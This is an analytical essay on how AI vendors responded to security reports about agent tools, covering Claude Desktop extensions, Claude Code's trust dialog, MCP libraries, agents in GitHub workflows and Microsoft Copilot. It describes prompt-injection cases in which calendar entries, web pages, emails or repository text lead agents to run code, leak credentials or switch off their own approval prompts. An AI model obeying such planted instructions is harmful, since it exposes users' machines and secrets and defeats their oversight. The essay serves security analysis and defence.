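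Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, has a marketplace of extensions that users install with one click. Each extension is an MCP server that runs on the user's machine. It has full system rights and, unlike a Chrome extension, does not run in a sandbox, so it can read any file, run commands and use stored passwords.

In July 2025 Koi Security reported flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. People had downloaded the extensions more than 350,000 times. The extensions put text from Claude into system commands without first making it safe. A malicious web page that Claude read while answering an ordinary question could therefore run an attacker's code. Koi demonstrated this with a harmless command that created a file. Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 out of 10 and released full fixes eight weeks after the report. Koi went public on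 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

The browser security company LayerX published the second case in February 2026. Its test user had connected Claude to Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude did so without asking. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports 50 affected extensions and gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.

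Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, objecting that it was not a vulnerability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against. LayerX's severity score is open to argument, because the user had to ask Claude to look at the calendar, and counting that request as user interaction would lower the CVSS version 3.0 score to 9.6.

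In both cases an outsider's text led to code running with full rights, but the tools the users had installed had different purposes. A connector for opening web pages isn't supposed to run commands, so Koi could point to a clear fault. Desktop Commander is supposed to run commands, so running one wasn't in itself a fault.

Excess permission was easier to see in the report Anthropic accepted. A tool for running commands needs broad rights, but a connector for Apple Notes doesn't need to read every file on the computer. The fix Koi describes only made the text safe before the extensions used it, and Koi reports no change to the extensions' system rights. If a similar mistake turns up in one of them, an attacker could again take control of the whole machine.

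LayerX objected to how Claude combined two tools. The user may have needed both the calendar and the command tool, but hadn't asked for calendar entries to control the command tool. LayerX argues that no legitimate task requires Claude to pass calendar data to such a tool without the user's explicit consent at least once. That may be a little too strong, since a developer could keep a calendar reminder to run a weekly build, but answering one prompt would take that developer very little effort.

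### Before and after the trust dialog

The second pair concerns the trust dialog that Claude Code shows when a developer opens a project.

In October 2025 Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had answered the startup trust dialog. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59536, gives the bug a severity score of 8.7 and classifies it as code injection. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a similar flaw, in which the code came through package manager plugins.

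*TrustFall*, a later report by the security company Adversa AI, describes what happens after the user agrees. A downloaded project contains an MCP server and a setting that approves it. Once the developer accepts the trust dialog, the server starts with the developer's full rights, before Claude has done anything. It can read login keys and other projects' source code outside the folder the developer trusted.

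Anthropic also declined this report as outside its threat model. It holds that accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration. In its view, CVE-2025-59536 crossed a boundary because code ran before the dialog, but the boundary is working as designed when code runs afterwards.

Adversa objects that users don't know what they are accepting, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary. In the dialog, users see the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The dialog doesn't mention MCP servers or anything outside the folder. Before version 2.1, it included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. Anthropic removed both.

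Adversa lists two more flaws that Anthropic fixed in early 2026. A project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker (CVE-2026-21852) or skip the trust dialog (CVE-2026-33068). Anthropic fixed each by no longer accepting the setting from project files. These fixes fit poorly with the idea that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, since Anthropic now refuses some of that configuration even when the user trusts the folder.

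Anthropic gave a similar answer when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode, Claude Code's classifier. The company said auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic called it a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". Rehberger concluded that the real boundary has to be operating-system isolation and control over network connections.

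### A feature in the protocol, a vulnerability in the products

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on MCP, shows that different companies can give opposite answers about the same behaviour. To start a local MCP server, an application runs a command named in its configuration. According to the report, Anthropic's official MCP libraries will run whatever command they receive. If an application lets outsiders influence that configuration, those outsiders can run commands on the application's machine.

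OX asked Anthropic to change the libraries, but Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". Anthropic held that this way of starting servers is a secure default and that developers are responsible for cleaning any input they pass to it.

Most downstream developers couldn't give that answer, because strangers could reach their products. OX lists ten affected products with CVE identifiers, but only nine of the identifiers are distinct because one appears twice. Its table marks three of the ten products as patched, while SecurityWeek reports more than 30 accepted disclosures and more than 10 patched vulnerabilities. On either count, many developers acknowledged the flaw as a vulnerability in their own products, although Anthropic did not consider it one in the protocol.

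OX cites more than 150 million downloads to show the scale of the problem, but one developer may download a library many times, and an application is exposed only if an attacker can influence its configuration. OX puts the number of vulnerable instances at up to 200,000.

### Agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a repository, such as a new comment or a proposed code change. Developers now use agents in these jobs to review code or sort bug reports. The jobs often hold passwords and access keys, and on a public repository strangers can write text that the agent will read. The mail assistant has the same problem because strangers can send it email.

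In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed that such text could make three agents reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and paid $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 but classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation. SecurityV0 (2026) reports that none of the flaws received a CVE identifier.

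Guan had argued that the agents held powerful tools and secrets in the same place where they read text from strangers. Google responded by adding instructions to the model's prompt and didn't change the agent's tools. Anthropic removed one tool, a command that lists running programs. Guan objected that a security reviewer should have only the tools a review needs. He thought the attack would still work in principle with different wording, but didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

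Later reports led to larger changes. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories, using the default configurations. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's settings. Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust, and OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs so that one stage couldn't plant instructions for a more privileged one.

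After Anthropic removed the agent's command line, Meged still got secrets out using read commands that the agent could run without approval. Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). An agent that loses its most dangerous tool can still have other ways to leak the same secret, so a vendor may also have to remove the agent's access to that secret.

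Google's change is the clearest case of a vendor narrowing a default as a security fix. Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder automatically when it ran unattended, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, which identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-12537. This is probably the flaw Meged presented. In its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), Google rates the flaw 10.0 and warns that the fix is a breaking change that may affect existing workflows.

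TrustFall also works unattended. When Claude Code runs in an automated job, the trust dialog never appears because nobody is there to answer it, and the project's MCP servers start anyway. Anthropic's refusal is weakest here, because it relies on the user's consent and nobody consented to the run. Whoever set up the job can't have inspected a change that a stranger proposes a month later, which weakens any argument that this person consented on behalf of every later run. The comparison with Google isn't exact, since Google's advisory also covers a way around the list of permitted tools, which more clearly breaks a rule.

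Vendors also act quickly when the exposed workflow is their own. Rein Daelman of Aikido Security reports that Google fixed a related weakness in its Gemini CLI repository within four days.

### Microsoft's Copilot vulnerabilities

Microsoft has issued CVE identifiers for several Copilot flaws that could let an outsider obtain a user's or a company's data. Nobody had agreed to let the outsider see the data, so an ordinary security rule had clearly failed. Microsoft therefore didn't need to decide whether Copilot had too much access.

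The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, but Copilot still reads its user's mail and documents, which is what people buy it for.

The second flaw was in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) describes an information disclosure and classifies it as command injection. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but Capsule Security, which had reported it, found that data could still get out, according to Claw Times. If so, the agent presumably kept its access to the data and a way to send it.

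Capsule told Salesforce about a similar flaw. Salesforce blocked the specific attack and made human confirmation the default for agents' actions involving email. The confirmation step doesn't change the agents' permissions.

A third flaw, CVE-2026-42824, let an attacker steal emails, security codes and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise after the victim clicked one link. Varonis, the security company that found it, called it critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). The attack combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws, which gave Microsoft specific bugs to fix. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* notes that the patch closed that path but left the underlying architecture unchanged. In August Microsoft patched another Copilot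 flaw that Varonis had found, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

In CVE-2025-53773, Microsoft came closer to treating a permission as the flaw. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes how a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot change a settings file so that it no longer had to ask before running commands. Hardly any task requires an agent to turn off its own supervision, so this permission was excessive almost by definition. Changing the setting also broke a rule, because the user had chosen to be asked.

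### Do vendors rarely accept the framing?

The table sets out fifteen of these decisions. "Framing" means what the report mainly presented as the flaw.

| Report | Framing | Vendor's answer | CVE | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security: Claude's desktop extensions | Unsafe handling of text | Anthropic accepted, 8.9 | None reported | Made text safe; no reported change to rights |
| LayerX: calendar event runs code | Full system rights, no barrier between tools | Anthropic declined | None | None |
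| Claude Code runs code early | Action before consent | Anthropic accepted, 8.7 | CVE-2025-59536 | Waits for the user's answer |
| Adversa AI: TrustFall | Uninformed consent | Anthropic declined | None | None |
| Rehberger: auto mode | Classifier misses an attack | Anthropic: working as designed | None reported | None reported |
| OX Security: MCP libraries | Unsafe design | Anthropic: "expected" | None for MCP; nine in other products | None to the protocol |
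| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Injection, with too many tools | Anthropic accepted, critical | None | Removed one tool |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Injection, with too many tools | Google accepted | None | Added instructions to the prompt |
| Guan: GitHub Copilot Agent | Injection, with too many tools | GitHub: known limitation, paid $500 | None | None reported |
| Meged: Claude Code in workflows | Unsafe defaults | Anthropic accepted | CVE-2026-54316 | Removed command line, then further patches |
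| Meged: Gemini CLI | Unsafe defaults | Google accepted, 10.0 | Probably CVE-2026-12537 | Redesigned what the agent trusts |
| Meged: OpenAI's Codex | Unsafe defaults | OpenAI accepted | None reported | Isolated jobs |
| EchoLeak: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Data leak | Microsoft accepted | CVE-2025-32711 | Closed the leak; access unchanged |
| Capsule: Copilot Studio | Data leak | Microsoft accepted, 7.5 | CVE-2026-21520 | Patched, but data could reportedly still leave |
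| Varonis: Copilot Enterprise | Data leak | Microsoft accepted, 6.5 | CVE-2026-42824 | Closed one path; architecture unchanged |

Vendors refused four of the fifteen reports outright and confirmed the other eleven, although GitHub's answer is borderline. At least four of the confirmed reports led the vendor to narrow what an agent could do or what it would trust. If changing the product counts as accepting that an agent had too much permission, such acceptance is not rare, but vendors seldom name excess permission as the vulnerability. The public accounts mostly describe an injection, a leak or a failed trust check, even where the fix removed a tool.

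This is partly because of how researchers write reports. Reward programmes usually require researchers to demonstrate impact, so they lead with the stolen key and put the unneeded permission further down. A vendor can then accept the report without taking a position on the permission.

These fifteen cases are a sample, and it isn't clear which way it leans. It could overrepresent refusals, because researchers have good reason to publish a report that a vendor has refused: there is no fix to wait for, and the refusal makes a better story. A vendor that narrows a token's permissions after a private report, meanwhile, may never mention it. But vendors surely also refuse some private reports that never become public. The share of accepted reports also depends on which cases the table includes. Adding the other Claude Code flaws that Anthropic fixed would raise that share, but those fixes are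 weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude to permissions.

The sample also relies heavily on one company. Anthropic made eight of the fifteen decisions, including all four refusals. It attracts researchers because it makes a popular coding agent and created MCP. Adversa tested the other vendors' tools only after Anthropic had replied, so it is unknown whether Google or Microsoft would have accepted TrustFall. Finding out whether vendors reject most reports of excess permission would require collecting every report they received, including the private ones, and sorting them by framing.

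### Consent and boundaries

Anthropic defended its rejection of LayerX's report on the grounds that the user must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". This argument is serious because most desktop software runs with its user's rights. A text editor can overwrite every document its owner can, and people don't report that as a vulnerability. People install a tool like Desktop Commander because they want an assistant that can run commands, and a vendor that treated their choice as a flaw would be overruling them. Anthropic advises users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

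LayerX and Adversa reply that users don't know what they have granted. Someone who approves a calendar connector and a command tool may never have considered that a stranger's invitation could pass instructions from one to the other. In TrustFall's case, Anthropic's own older dialog and Google's dialog both show that a clearer question was possible. Adversa found that Gemini CLI lists a project's MCP servers by name before starting them and Cursor's tool at least warns about them, while the tools from Anthropic and GitHub do neither. All four default to "yes".

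The reply is a good answer to the claim that users consented, but a better dialog might not protect many users. Adversa says that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, and tired people approve clearly dangerous commands. A list of server names would help a careful developer, but an attacker can call a malicious server "linter", after a common tool for checking code. Adversa's other proposal, to stop project files from approving their own servers, seems better because it doesn't rely on anybody reading the prompt.

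Anthropic's second argument, that no boundary was crossed, is harder to answer. A vendor needs a definite boundary so that it can promise to fix anything that crosses it. Trusting a software project normally means being willing to run its code, since developers have to run code to build and test it. If harm after the user accepts the trust dialog counted as a vulnerability in the tool, almost any malicious project would expose one. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* and SecurityWeek both report that Anthropic stood by this position on TrustFall.

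Adversa responds that Anthropic doesn't apply the line consistently. If a project tries to switch on the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code shows a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. Claude Code shows no such warning when a project approves its own MCP server, although the server starts without any decision by Claude. Anthropic answers that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other. That may be right as a rule for deciding what counts as a vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why users should get a prominent warning about the bypass mode and none about the MCP server, which is the more direct danger.

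### Who chooses the configuration

When Anthropic told OX that developers must clean their own input, it relied on a normal division of labour in software. Whoever maintains a library that starts programs can't know which programs an application legitimately needs. If the library refused unfamiliar commands, it would break applications that need them, and their developers would probably switch the check off. The application's developer knows who can reach the application, what the commands should be and which machine they will run on. Similarly, a company that puts an agent in a workflow chooses which secrets the workflow holds.

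Researchers answer that most people never choose their settings. In Meged's tests, the agents leaked secrets even in the vendors' own repositories, under the vendors' default settings. If the companies that build these agents can't configure them safely, it is hard to expect a small software team to do so. Meged advised customers to "read the defaults, not the documentation". The argument from defaults is probably the researchers' most successful, and it preceded the largest changes in the table.

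OX also argues that a single change to Anthropic's libraries could have protected every project that used them. Instead, OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures, and some products remained unpatched. It suggests restricting commands to a permitted list or to those declared in advance in a manifest.

Fixing a flaw once upstream is usually better than fixing it in thirty downstream products, but OX's own findings suggest that this fix wouldn't protect everybody at once. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX lists, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX got around it by giving a permitted command harmful arguments. Existing applications would also have to install the new library to be protected. A safer upstream default would still reduce mistakes by developers who had never thought about the problem, and there seem to be many of them. Developers would still have to check who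 can write their configuration.

Roy Paz, LayerX's principal researcher, thinks the companies should settle this division openly, with a "shared responsibility" model specifying who secures which layer. Cloud providers already publish such models. Researchers would then at least know where to send a report, though vendors would still have to decide how much of the work to take on themselves.

### What the agent needs and what narrowing would break

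Vendors can also argue that nobody has agreed on which permissions an agent needs, especially a coding agent, whose work varies with the project. If a vendor accepted a researcher's opinion about what the agent needs as proof of a vulnerability, anyone who thought the product should do less could report one. But with CVE-2025-59536, testers can check whether code ran before the user answered the trust dialog, and they will all get the same result.

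The argument is much weaker for an agent with one job. Guan could reasonably say what a security review requires, because a reviewer reads code and reports on it. A vendor's later fix can also supply the missing baseline. After Anthropic removed the command line from its agent in GitHub workflows, it was hard to argue that the agent had needed it. But researchers can use this evidence only after the vendor has made the change.

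The remaining objection is that narrower permissions would make the product worse. Microsoft 365 Copilot is useful because it can search everything its user can open, and UC Today describes that breadth as the product's core value. If Copilot could read only three folders, it would leak less but answer fewer questions. Google warned that its Gemini CLI fix might break existing workflows, which shows that restrictions can disrupt customers' work too. LayerX observes that vendors tend to resist fixes that would restrict a model's autonomy or require redesigned connections between tools.

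Google made its change anyway, which suggests that vendors will accept some breakage when the danger is bad enough. The change was also fairly narrow, since the part affecting folder trust concerned unattended runs, where there was no user to ask. Some restrictions have almost no effect on legitimate users. For example, Anthropic's fix for Claude Cowork blocks requests to its service that lack the session's own credential, which legitimate requests already had. Evoke Security's *PromptFix* points out that other web addresses the customer has approved remain open, and blocking those would interfere with real work.

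Vendors therefore have a good reason to refuse a general demand for less access, but that reason doesn't apply to every permission. A researcher who asks Microsoft to stop Copilot from reading mail is asking for a different product. But Anthropic could meet a request to stop a downloaded project from approving its own server by requiring one extra decision from the minority of users who rely on that setting.

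### Narrower permissions as features

A vendor that declines a report may already offer the protection the researcher wants. Anthropic lets a computer's owner or a company's administrators install a "managed" settings file for Claude Code that no project can override. The file can forbid projects from approving their own MCP servers and allow only named servers. Adversa says this stops the whole TrustFall attack on that machine. It protects more broadly than Anthropic's patch for CVE-2025-59536, which only delayed the servers until the user had answered the prompt.

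Anthropic documents these settings as an option for administrators. Help Net Security reports that Polyakov of Adversa AI has rarely seen a company use the locked-down version and has more often seen the opposite. Individual developers are even less likely to find the locked-down version, because they would first have to learn that the `enableAllProjectMcpServers` setting can let a stranger's program run on their computer.

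By shipping the narrower permission as a feature, a vendor avoids an embarrassing CVE record, lets customers who depend on the old behaviour keep it, and doesn't have to promise that the control will stop every attack. But Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature, so an attack that gets past it doesn't break a security promise, and the next researcher who finds one can expect the same answer.

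Customers can also miss a new setting because their scanning software doesn't flag it. A CVE record lists the affected versions, so the software can alert an administrator to old copies. The companies that most need a managed settings file are probably those where nobody reads Claude Code's documentation, and their scanning software will keep reporting that everything is up to date.
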